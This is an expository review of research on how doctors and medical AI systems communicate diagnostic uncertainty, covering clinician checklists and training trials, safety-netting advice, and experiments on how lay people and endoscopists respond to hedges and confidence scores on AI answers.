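Doctors often avoid numbers because many patients have low numeracy, meaning they find numbers hard to understand and use. About half of the participants in the trials by Holst and colleagues failed at least one of three numeracy questions, even though nearly half of all participants had a college degree.

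It is unclear whether less numerate patients do better with words. Andreadis and colleagues could draw no conclusion about numeracy because too few of the studies they reviewed had reported it. They cite research in which less numerate people felt less comfortable with numerical risks, but a patient can feel comfortable with "rare" and still misjudge the risk by a factor of a hundred. Holst and colleagues found no credible sign that numeracy changed the effect of their wording, but most of their groups had fewer than 100 people in each country, so they could have missed a substantial difference. The 2011 experiments on cancer risk also examined numeracy, but the influences they reported were format and optimism.

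A better response to low numeracy may be to use a different kind of number. The 2026 review of drug leaflets reports that some readers estimate risks more accurately from counts of people, such as "8 in 100", than from percentages. In one study of 187 people, such counts improved accuracy for two of four side effects and increased satisfaction compared with words. These findings don't show that counts make ranges easier to grasp, since "between 50 and 200 in 1,000" and "5% to 20%" both give the reader two figures to keep in mind.

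## Training trials and checklists for clinicians

A doctor can choose words and numbers well and still leave out something the patient needs, such as what to do if the pain comes back at night. Most of the British hospital doctors who talked through the headache case had received no formal teaching on how to discuss uncertainty. Researchers in the United States have tried to make up for the lack of teaching with a checklist for emergency departments and a leaflet for primary care.

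### The Uncertainty Communication Checklist

The Uncertainty Communication Checklist is for doctors who are sending a patient home from an emergency department without a diagnosis. Rising, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Uncertainty Communication Checklist*, describe how they built it between 2017 and 2019. They wrote a draft with advice from a panel of health professionals and patient advocates, then revised it after two rounds of focus groups with patients in Philadelphia and Chicago. Patients contributed to six of the 12 development steps and influenced which items were included and how they were worded.

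Thomas Jefferson University's *Uncertainty Communication Competence Instrument* (2019) gives the 21 items and the rules for scoring them:

| Part of the conversation | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Say that the patient is going home; ask whether anyone else should join the conversation |
| Test results | Say that no "dangerous" or "life-threatening" condition has been found; name the diagnoses considered, in lay terms; explain what the results mean; invite questions; ask whether the patient expected anything else |
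| Uncertain diagnosis | Suggest possible causes; say clearly that there is no confirmed explanation; acknowledge that the symptoms are real; explain what an emergency department is for; say that many patients leave without an answer |
| Next steps | Describe how the symptoms may develop; discuss further tests; say whom to see and when |
| Home care | Suggest a way to manage symptoms; cover any changes in medication; ask about questions or likely problems |
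| Reasons to return | Name the specific symptoms or events that should bring the patient straight back |
| General | Make eye contact; ask about any other concerns |

The scoring rules are strict about wording. A doctor who says that no "serious" condition was found gets no point. *Strategies to Effectively Communicate Diagnostic Uncertainty to Patients, Families, and Caregivers* (McCarthy, 2025) notes a preference for "dangerous" or "life-threatening" instead. "Your chest X-ray was normal" fails unless the doctor explains what that means for the patient. "Return if you feel worse" also fails, because it doesn't tell the patient what to look for.

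To get full marks, a doctor has to both admit not knowing the cause and suggest what it might be. The experiment with American parents did not test that combination.

Surprisingly, no checklist item covers the chance that a test has missed something. In one sample answer, the doctor tells a patient with a normal chest X-ray that "we know" there is no lung infection. An X-ray can miss early pneumonia, so a doctor could earn the point by sounding more certain than the result justifies.

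To set a passing standard, the developers asked 25 patients and 13 directors of training programmes to judge how well a competent doctor should do on each item. The patients' answers implied a pass mark of 84% and the directors' 88%. The average, 86%, works out at 19 of the 21 items. Individual judges' pass marks ranged from 45% to 98%, however, and only 25 of the 240 eligible patients took part.

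Every checklist item is worth one point, so a doctor can miss any two and still pass. A doctor could pass without telling the patient that there is no diagnosis or listing the reasons to return, which are probably the two worst items to leave out.

### The training trial

The same group then tested whether training could bring doctors up to this standard. They randomized 109 emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) at two sites to receive the training either immediately or after a delay. Each resident first discharged an actor playing a patient, and the actor scored the conversation.

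In *Simulation-based mastery learning compared to standard education for discussing diagnostic uncertainty* (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, 2020), residents got feedback on their first attempt at discussing diagnostic uncertainty, worked through an online course and practised with actors over video. They could also play a phone game in which they picked the better of two phrases and then explained their choice. The approach is called mastery learning because trainees keep practising until they reach the standard, however long that takes.

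At the first retest, 16 to 19 weeks after the start, 29 of the 55 residents in the trained group passed (52.7%), compared with two of the 54 still waiting for training (3.7%). This was a larger difference than the 35% versus 10% the researchers had planned for. The actors did not know which group a resident was in. Syfrah (2019), which republishes the trial's registration, notes that the pandemic interrupted the study, but the residents had finished this retest by February 18, 2020.

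Almost half of the trained residents still fell short at that point. The trial mainly shows that doctors can learn the checklist, because the trained residents had studied the list that the actors used to score them and the waiting group had not. The cases also left out much of what makes these conversations hard. All the test results were normal, and the researchers told residents not to order more tests or admit anyone, whereas a real doctor may still be wondering whether the patient should go home.

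Most importantly, the trial used actors, who had no illness that could get worse, so it could not show whether real patients understood more, worried less or came back when they needed to. McCarthy and colleagues said in advance that they would not assess patient outcomes because the funding did not allow it.

*Sustained Impact* (McCarthy, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the same doctors four years later. Of the 109 doctors, 65 replied, and 74% of those said they used the skills they had learned "often" or "all the time". Doctors who had stopped using the skills may have been less likely to reply. If none of those who didn't reply used them often, the true share would be about 44%. By then every participant had been offered the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

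The doctors also rated which items future courses should keep. They most valued telling the patient that no dangerous or life-threatening condition had been found, which 90% called "very important". This reassurance is useful if the tests were good enough to support it.

### Moving the checklist into real care

A later trial, registered as NCT06638021, involves real patients. *Targeted EHR-Based Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty (TECU) in the Emergency Department* (McCarthy, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built into the electronic health record. When a doctor discharges someone with a symptom-based diagnosis such as "chest pain", an alert prompts the doctor to discuss the uncertainty. It also links to the checklist and prints a handout for the patient.

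The alert depends on what the doctor types, so a doctor who is too sure of the cause and enters "acid reflux" will never see it, even though that doctor's patient may need the conversation more.

The researchers aim to enrol 300 patients at one site in Philadelphia and compare those who leave before the tool is introduced with those who leave afterwards. They don't randomize patients, so a change in staff or in how busy the department is could look like an effect of the tool. According to Syfrah (2024), the main outcome is the score on a 30-item questionnaire about how uncertain patients feel, which ranges from 30 to 150.

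The score could fall because the checklist made patients surer about when to return, which would be a gain, but it could also fall if a doctor wrongly told everyone that they had a pulled muscle. Reporting the questions about the diagnosis separately from those about managing at home would help distinguish these cases.

FindATrial's *Improving communication about diagnostic uncertainty in the emergency department* still listed the trial as under way in June 2026. The researchers expected to finish collecting data for the main outcome on October 31, 2026, and the rest by July 2027.

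### A leaflet for primary care

Patients who see a GP usually have someone to go back to, but they may not remember what the GP said. Khazen, Mirica and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty*, designed a one-page leaflet for patients. The doctor dictates it during the visit while the patient listens and can add to it or correct it, and the patient takes home a printed copy.

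The leaflet has six parts:

- the most likely diagnosis and the alternatives
- what to watch for and what happens next
- how soon the patient should improve
- the limits of the examination and tests
- how to reach the clinic
- space for the patient's own notes

For the patient with the red shin, it might name inflammation from the knock as the most likely cause and infection as a less likely one. It would add that early infection can be hard to recognise, and say when the redness should start to fade. The leaflet also covers the limits of tests, which the emergency checklist leaves out.

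The first draft was two pages long, and one page explained diagnostic uncertainty in general. Some patients in the focus groups thought that page read like a legal caveat, so the researchers cut most of it and focused the rest on the patient's own problem. Many of these patients belonged to advocacy groups and had experienced a diagnostic error, which may have made them quicker to suspect an excuse.

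Two doctors tried the final version with 15 patients, all of whom said it improved their care. Both doctors had helped design it, there was no comparison group, and the pandemic ended the study before the researchers could recruit more people. The doctors found that the template reminded them to discuss uncertainty. They had also hoped to use the dictated text as their clinical notes, but couldn't make one text serve both purposes. A busier doctor might therefore see the leaflet as extra work.

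### Thirteen recommendations and the evidence for them

The checklist and the leaflet are two answers to a question on which many people have given advice. Niki Medendorp and colleagues collected that advice in *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians’ communication of uncertainty*, which covers 47 publications up to July 2019. They condensed it into 13 recommendations:

| Recommendation | Publications giving it | Studies offering support |
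|---|---|---|
| Warn patients beforehand that the outcome may be uncertain | 8 | 2 |
| Ask about the patient's preferences and ways of coping | 11 | 2 |
| Acknowledge uncertainty openly and explain the evidence | 11 | 3 |
| Adjust how much uncertainty to express | 3 | 3 |
| Outline the possible scenarios | 6 | 2 |
| Be clear, concrete and structured | 7 | None directly |
| Look and sound confident | 3 | 1 |
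| Check that the patient has understood | 2 | 1, indirectly |
| Plan together for future uncertainty | 5 | None |
| Give some sense of control | 7 | 2 |
| Give hope | 7 | 2 |
| Respond to emotions | 10 | None |
| Stress continued involvement in care | 5 | None |

Of the 47 publications, 23 based their advice on their own data, but the findings directly supported that advice in only 13 of them. Another 19 relied on earlier literature, and five cited nothing.

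A study cited in support of advice may not show that the advice works. One of the two studies behind the advice to give hope observed cancer doctors alternating bad news with good, which shows that some doctors do this but not that it helps. Advice without a study behind it also isn't necessarily wrong. Most people would agree without a trial, for example, that doctors should speak clearly.

Some of the recommendations conflict, most obviously openness and adjusting to the patient. Three studies support each, but they measured different things. The studies favouring openness found that carers preferred it, that people receiving genetic counselling could take an active part in handling an uncertain diagnosis, and that cancer patients gained a more realistic picture of survival. The studies favouring adjustment measured confidence, trust and anxiety. Even if both sets of findings are true,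 a doctor still has to decide whether a patient's understanding matters more than their comfort.

The evidence for adjusting to the patient also doesn't quite fit the advice, because its three studies examined explicit or implicit wording, not whether doctors can tell which kind a patient needs. Many publications recommend tailoring the conversation, but Medendorp and colleagues found few practical suggestions for how to do it.

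The recommendations also conflict, less obviously, on vagueness. One is that doctors should avoid it, but another is to say "maybe" to patients who react badly to "I don't know". One of the reviewed papers warns that patients may take vague wording about bad news as a way of softening it. They might then conclude that the doctor was sure of the worst.

### Whether safety-netting brings patients back

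Safety-netting is the part of these tools that could most directly prevent harm. If a doctor has missed something, the patient's return gives someone a second chance to find it. But the patient first has to understand the advice, remember it, recognise the warning sign, decide to act and get seen in time. If each of these five steps succeeded 90% of the time, only 59% of patients would complete them all. A leaflet may help patients remember the advice, but it doesn't remove practical barriers such as a lack of childcare.

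The argument for safety-netting rests mostly on this reasoning and on cases where its absence seems to have done harm, such as that of the Australian patient who did not realise that gastroenteritis was only a provisional diagnosis. Direct evidence is scarce. Medendorp and colleagues found no empirical support for making follow-up plans with patients, and Cox and Fritz acknowledge a similar lack of evidence. *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* relies on British hospital doctors' responses to written cases, so there were no patients to follow the advice.

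*Development and Validation of the Emergency Department Transitions Measure* (Beachy, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that few interventions at discharge from emergency departments reduce return visits within 30 days. It introduces a ten-item questionnaire on how well patients think their discharge went, which should make future trials easier to compare. Beachy and colleagues checked it against other questionnaires, so it is not yet known whether patients who give high scores are more likely to come back in time.

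Counting return visits won't show whether safety-netting works either, because good advice should bring some patients back and spare others the trip. Suppose 1,000 people go home without a diagnosis, and ten of them have a dangerous condition that the doctors missed. After vague advice, 200 people return, including six of the ten. After specific advice, 150 return, including nine of the ten. After false reassurance, the total is the same as after specific advice, but only four of the ten return.

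A useful trial would therefore have to count how many of the ten came back in time, which requires many patients. At the same rate, the 300 people in the health-record trial would include about three with a missed dangerous condition. A randomized trial would need about 32 such patients in each group, or roughly 6,400 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in timely returns from six in ten to nine in ten.

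## Experiments with lay users of medical AI

A company can change how its AI assistant expresses uncertainty for every user at once, while doctors have to learn to talk about uncertainty one at a time. Researchers can also vary an AI's wording more cleanly than a doctor's, because only the words change. The best of their experiments measured whether people ended up with the right answer, which the experiments with filmed doctors did not.

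### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on which much of the later work builds. In it, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer unaided, and they could consult any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, "AI system A". The researchers had taken these answers, with small edits, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and they picked the questions so that four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong.

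One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In another group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the last group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
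| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Did their own internet search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) | | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The group without AI never saw the AI's answers, so the 58.4% is how often people reached the same answer on their own. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had weaker, nonsignificant effects in the same direction.

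Lower agreement could mean that people rejected more wrong answers, more right answers or both. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, the table allows a rough estimate:

agreement with right answers = agreement + accuracy − 50%

agreement with wrong answers = agreement − accuracy + 50%

Without hedges, people agreed with about 95% of the AI's right answers and 67% of its wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they agreed with about 98% and 52%. (These figures are approximate because the percentages in the table are estimates from statistical models.) So overreliance fell, with no sign that underreliance rose. Kim and colleagues also attribute the gain to less overreliance, based on an exploratory analysis. But the AI still misled many people who saw the hedges, since people without AI made the same mistakes only about 34% of the time.

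The gain also looks less impressive next to the group without AI, which scored 74.2% and worked faster (1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 with unhedged answers). The researchers did not test whether this group differed from the hedged groups. On these figures, first-person hedges roughly offset the harm done by an unreliable AI. The best current systems are wrong much less often, and such hedges may stop helping once a system is accurate enough.

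The most important limitation is that the experiment did not test calibrated hedging. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a right answer was as likely to have a hedge as a wrong one, and the hedges could not help participants decide which answers to reject.

A few uninformative hedges seem to have made people more careful with everything the AI told them. People who saw first-person hedges on some answers were about as accurate on the unhedged answers (74%) as on the hedged ones (76%), and both figures are well above the 64% in the group that saw no hedges. They still searched the internet more often when an answer had a hedge (34%) than when it didn't (23%).

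The direct comparison of the two kinds of hedge found no significant difference in accuracy. Any difference in their effects may depend on whose ignorance they suggest, as in the GMC's distinction between personal and inherent uncertainty. "I'm not sure" gives people a reason to look the answer up, while "It's not clear" suggests that nobody knows. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

First-person hedges also made people less inclined to use the system again, while impersonal hedges did not. A company that chose its wording to maximize returning users would therefore tend to pick impersonal hedges, which have less evidence of benefit.

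### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Hedges might help more if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing this, but it used exam and trivia questions on many subjects, and its models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which researchers can treat as the model's confidence, but users normally see only the text. The researchers showed people a question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People's estimates matched the models' accuracy less well than the models' own confidence did, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models'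 accuracy.

People were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose someone rates two right answers at 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones at 70% and 40%. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the explanations scored about 0.6. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

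In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer when its explanation expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot's long answer about a sore leg may therefore seem more reliable than a short one even when it is no more likely to be correct.

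To simulate a calibrated assistant, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed, but when people had to choose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate.

Well-matched wording probably failed to raise accuracy because people knew which answers to doubt but not what to replace them with. They kept the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. They had only their own knowledge and the AI's explanation to go on. Participants in the medical experiment could look things up, which may be why random hedges raised accuracy there.

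### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. An assistant might be right that a drug treats high blood pressure but wrong about the dose. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether marking uncertainty in more detail helps.

In one experiment, 192 Americans with degrees received eight hard medical questions from the collection that Kim and colleagues had used. As in that earlier study, half of the AI's answers were wrong. The uncertainty estimates came from the model itself, so they were not random, but such estimates are often too low when the model is wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group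 saw red shading on the words for which the model's uncertainty was higher.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Per answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Per reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Per word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more, both when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). People relied on the AI more but did not get better at choosing when to rely on it, so the effects on accuracy almost cancelled out.

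The experiment did not isolate the cause, but one plausible explanation is that marking a few words in red makes all the others look safe. The earlier experiment showed a hint of the same effect. People who saw impersonal hedges on half the answers agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged ones, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. That difference is small and could be due to chance.

Shading may also have marked the wrong things, because it showed how likely the model had been to choose each word rather than how likely the statement was to be true. If a model gives "usual" and "typical" similar probabilities, the shading may mark a harmless word, while a false dose that the model gives a high probability stays unmarked. Some participants still found the shading helpful for deciding what to check.

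People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step, by contrast, looked elsewhere less often than those who saw none. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56%, and did a web search for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without going elsewhere. One participant didn't check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. But the same model had produced the answer, the arguments against it and the scores, so examining the diagram was not an independent check.

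A more favorable interpretation is that the diagram may have spared people web searches they didn't need. Those who saw it searched for 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones, while the group that wasn't shown uncertainty had no significant difference of this kind. But the people who saw the diagram were no more accurate, so it is hard to call this an improvement.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy may not have improved because the model was overconfident or because the questions were very hard. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right. With 48 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

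Telling people what to do about a doubtful passage may help more. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the passages most worth checking, explains what may be wrong with them and suggests how to respond. The tool made checking more efficient and less tiring than confidence marks alone did. Only 18 people took part, and the texts were not medical, so the approach still needs to be tested on health questions.

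### Labels, percentages and sources

The simplest alternative is to put a label under the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied "factuality indicators", their term for features such as confidence ratings and source links that help people judge whether an answer is true. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 American AI users and ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

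In the experiment, each person read one short conversation with either a right or a wrong answer. The topic was snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose. Some people also saw a confidence indicator, such as "high confidence" or "30%", which the researchers set high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

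People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence one rated it at 3.62. In the same groups, the averages were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The indicators were unrelated to whether the answers were right, but they affected people's ratings as much as correctness did. Both effects were small. People were somewhat more sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

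When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, average trust rose by 0.45 points if it was and fell by 1.42 if it wasn't. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Confident errors damaged trust the most, which is a good reason for companies to avoid overconfident labels. But someone who asks about a dose at home is not told afterwards whether the answer was right, so their first impression may be the only one they form.

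The interviews suggest one reason confidence indicators had so little effect. Some people took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to verify it. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. The difference matters for drug doses, because an answer can be 85% accurate and still give the wrong number of milligrams.

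In the survey, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, and searching online was one of the most common. Interviewees liked having sources they could inspect, though some admitted they wouldn't look at them if they were in a hurry.

A list of sources can also reassure people who never open them. One participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment assumed an answer was right if the title of a linked page seemed to agree with it.

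### General warnings

Most chatbots display a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a much fuller warning. Of the 500 American participants, 116 saw only the disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models with an example of a flawed health conversation. In one example, a user mentions a partner and the chatbot wrongly assumes the partner is a husband. Some of them read about general risks and others about risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models work. All participants then read the same five health conversations and answered questions about their trust in AI.

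The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, or by 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45). If trust follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted AI more than the average card reader did. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect.

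The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their comments, many people concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

However, confidence is a poor measure of success here, because becoming less confident may be an improvement for someone who was wrongly sure. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were surest about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most in people with little knowledge of AI, and only the more knowledgeable became more confident. These comparisons were exploratory, and the quiz used to measure knowledge had only two questions.

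The effect also depended on what people wanted from the AI. After reading the cards, people's preferences shifted from AI towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help in living with a condition. They still preferred AI for company when they felt lonely. That may be because the cards mostly warned about bad information, which matters less to someone who wants to be heard.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted each piece of advice, so the lower trust may have led them to reject more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice.

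Ordinary disclaimers may have even less effect. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. Disclaimers did not consistently make people more willing to seek a second opinion. Tone also mattered little, since people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. People may therefore miss a mild hedge, just as readers overlooked words like "around" in the experiments on numbers.

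People could still often tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Between 62% and 87% thought the accurate answers were accurate, compared with 11% to 36% for the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate answers that people believed most often were about a headache with disturbed vision (36%) and chest pain (27%), both of which can be dangerous. This evidence is weaker than that from the other experiments because the researchers judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician, and did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently. An apparent effect of a disclaimer might therefore come from the answer it was attached to.

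### The same advice from a doctor or an AI

People may react differently to the same words from a doctor and from an AI assistant. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* cites earlier research suggesting that people tend to prefer and follow advice from human physicians. One proposed explanation is that people think an algorithm is less able to take their individual characteristics into account.

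*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* varied only the stated source of the advice, which was a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. People rated the advice as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathic (d = 0.27) when they thought it came from a human alone. They found it equally easy to understand under all three labels. They rated advice labeled as coming from a human working with an AI no higher than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone.

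These differences are modest, and what the advice recommends can matter as much. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 American adults that advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice more credible, but whether the advice fitted common sense had a similar and sometimes larger effect, especially when the stakes were high. One accurate piece of advice went against what most people expect by recommending that chest discomfort be treated as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely in that patient. An assistant that gives a correct but surprising answer may lose credibility whether or not it hedges.

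The preference for humans also seems to depend more on the label than on the writing. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 142 people, varying the true and stated author of each text separately. Participants trusted text more when it was labeled as written by a human professional. Yet they trusted text written by a language model more than text written by professionals, whichever label it carried. People who prefer doctors in principle may still find a chatbot's answer more convincing.

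*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that people consider AI answers as valid as doctors' answers, even when the AI answers have low accuracy.

Evidence on combining doctors and AI is mixed. *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust* reports a trial of apps that assess skin cancer risk, in which average trust was about 77 when a dermatologist supervised the AI and 66 when the AI worked alone. People also intended more strongly to follow the supervised advice. These results differ from the experiment in which a joint label did no better than an AI label, perhaps because "supervised by a dermatologist" makes clear who is responsible for checking.

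Patients may think less of doctors who say they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if they were said to use AI, even for administrative work. Willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16 out of 5 when the doctor used AI for diagnosis. In Ogden's older survey, by contrast, patients saw little harm in a doctor looking something up on a computer. Patients may distinguish between a doctor who checks a fact and one who delegates the reasoning, though neither study tested this.

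Almost all of these comparisons record opinions. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how design affects trust in AI, and 24 of them measured trust only by asking people about it.

None of these experiments on doctors and AI also varied how unsure the advice sounded, and no published study seems to combine the two. We therefore don't know whether saying "I'm not sure" reduces trust in an AI more than trust in a doctor. First-person hedges made people less willing to use "AI system A", while the doctor in the British videos lost little or no trust by expressing doubt openly. But that doctor also explained more, whereas the AI only added a phrase. People might have stayed willing to use the AI if it had explained its doubts too.

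## Experiments with clinicians who see AI uncertainty

Unlike many lay people, clinicians usually have their own diagnosis to compare with an AI's answer, so what they do when the AI disagrees matters most. Two studies recorded this for endoscopists, who examine the gut with a camera. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, summarise both studies but misreport one result.

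### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Polyps are growths in the bowel, and some can turn into cancer. Endoscopists can judge a polyp by its appearance, but only a laboratory examination of the tissue can confirm what it is. In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2024), van der Zander, Roumans and colleagues asked 23 endoscopists to diagnose 60 polyps. The endoscopists first diagnosed each polyp unaided, then saw the AI's prediction (benign or premalignant) and gave a final diagnosis. Some predictions came with a confidence score.

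Endoscopists' accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%, but they switched to the AI's diagnosis in only 183 of 501 disagreements. They accepted a correct prediction or rejected a wrong one in 244 disagreements (48.7%). The researchers call this appropriate trust "common", but with only two possible diagnoses, choosing at random in each disagreement would have worked about as well.

Accuracy still improved because the endoscopists had been wrong in most of these disagreements to begin with. A rough calculation shows this. If every endoscopist diagnosed every polyp (1,380 diagnoses) and changed only diagnoses that differed from the AI's, the 7.3-point rise equals about 101 more right answers. Each switch to a right prediction adds one right answer and each switch to a wrong one removes one, so

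right switches + wrong switches = 183

right switches − wrong switches ≈ 101

This gives about 142 right switches and 41 wrong ones. The other 102 of the 244 must be wrong predictions that the endoscopists rejected.

The other study was about Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists assess 96 videos with and without an AI that marks suspicious areas with a heatmap. They published the counts, so the same comparison needs no assumptions.

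| When doctor and AI first disagreed | Polyps (estimated) | Barrett's oesophagus |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepted the AI's right answer | 142 of 358 (40%) | 86 of 240 (36%) |
| Doctor accepted the AI's wrong answer | 41 of 143 (29%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Doctor's final answer was right | 244 of 501 (49%) | 136 of 310 (44%) |
| AI's answer was right | 358 of 501 (71%) | 240 of 310 (77%) |

In both studies, doctors accepted right advice only slightly more often than wrong advice. Rejecting right advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice, because the AI was right in most disagreements.

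In the Barrett's study, doctors gave a wrong final answer despite correct AI advice in 165 of 1,034 decisions, or 16%. In 154 of those, they kept their original mistake. Doctors also reached the right answer in 55 cases where the AI was wrong, so always following the AI would have produced a net gain of 110 correct decisions, or about 11%. Roser and colleagues suggest a gain of about 16%, which is too high because it doesn't subtract those 55 cases.

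In the study, doctors changed 31 of 710 initially correct diagnoses (4%) to wrong ones after AI assistance, 20 of them when the AI was wrong. Baydili and colleagues report the share as 9% and treat it as overreliance. The study's abstract gives the same figure, but the detailed results show that the 9% is 11 of the 122 changes doctors made. In those 11 cases, the AI was right and the doctor moved away from its diagnosis, which is the opposite of overreliance.

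Always following the AI would still be a poor general rule. Baydili and colleagues describe a study of polyps in several hospitals in which experienced endoscopists were right 75.2% of the time and the AI 71.6%, so these doctors would have done worse by always deferring to it. Doctors need a way to tell which of the AI's answers to doubt, and a confidence score is supposed to provide one.

### How the display changed what doctors did

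The score in the polyp study ran from 0 for a benign prediction to 100 for a premalignant one, so a score of 5 meant the AI rated the polyp as almost certainly benign. Showing endoscopists the score made them less likely to adopt the AI's prediction, except when the score was above 60.

Some endoscopists may have misread a low score as low confidence. Others may have understood the score but been cautious, since trusting a wrong benign prediction could leave a dangerous polyp in place, while rejecting a correct one leads to an unnecessary procedure. Showing "benign, 95% confident" to some doctors and "5" to others would help distinguish between these explanations. Endoscopists also used the AI less when the researchers made it mandatory than when it was optional.

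Many endoscopists never see a confidence score from their AI system. The *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* reports that three commercial polyp systems tested in clinical studies (CAD-EYE, GI-GENIUS and EndoBRAIN) can only label a polyp as neoplastic (an abnormal growth of cells) or non-neoplastic.

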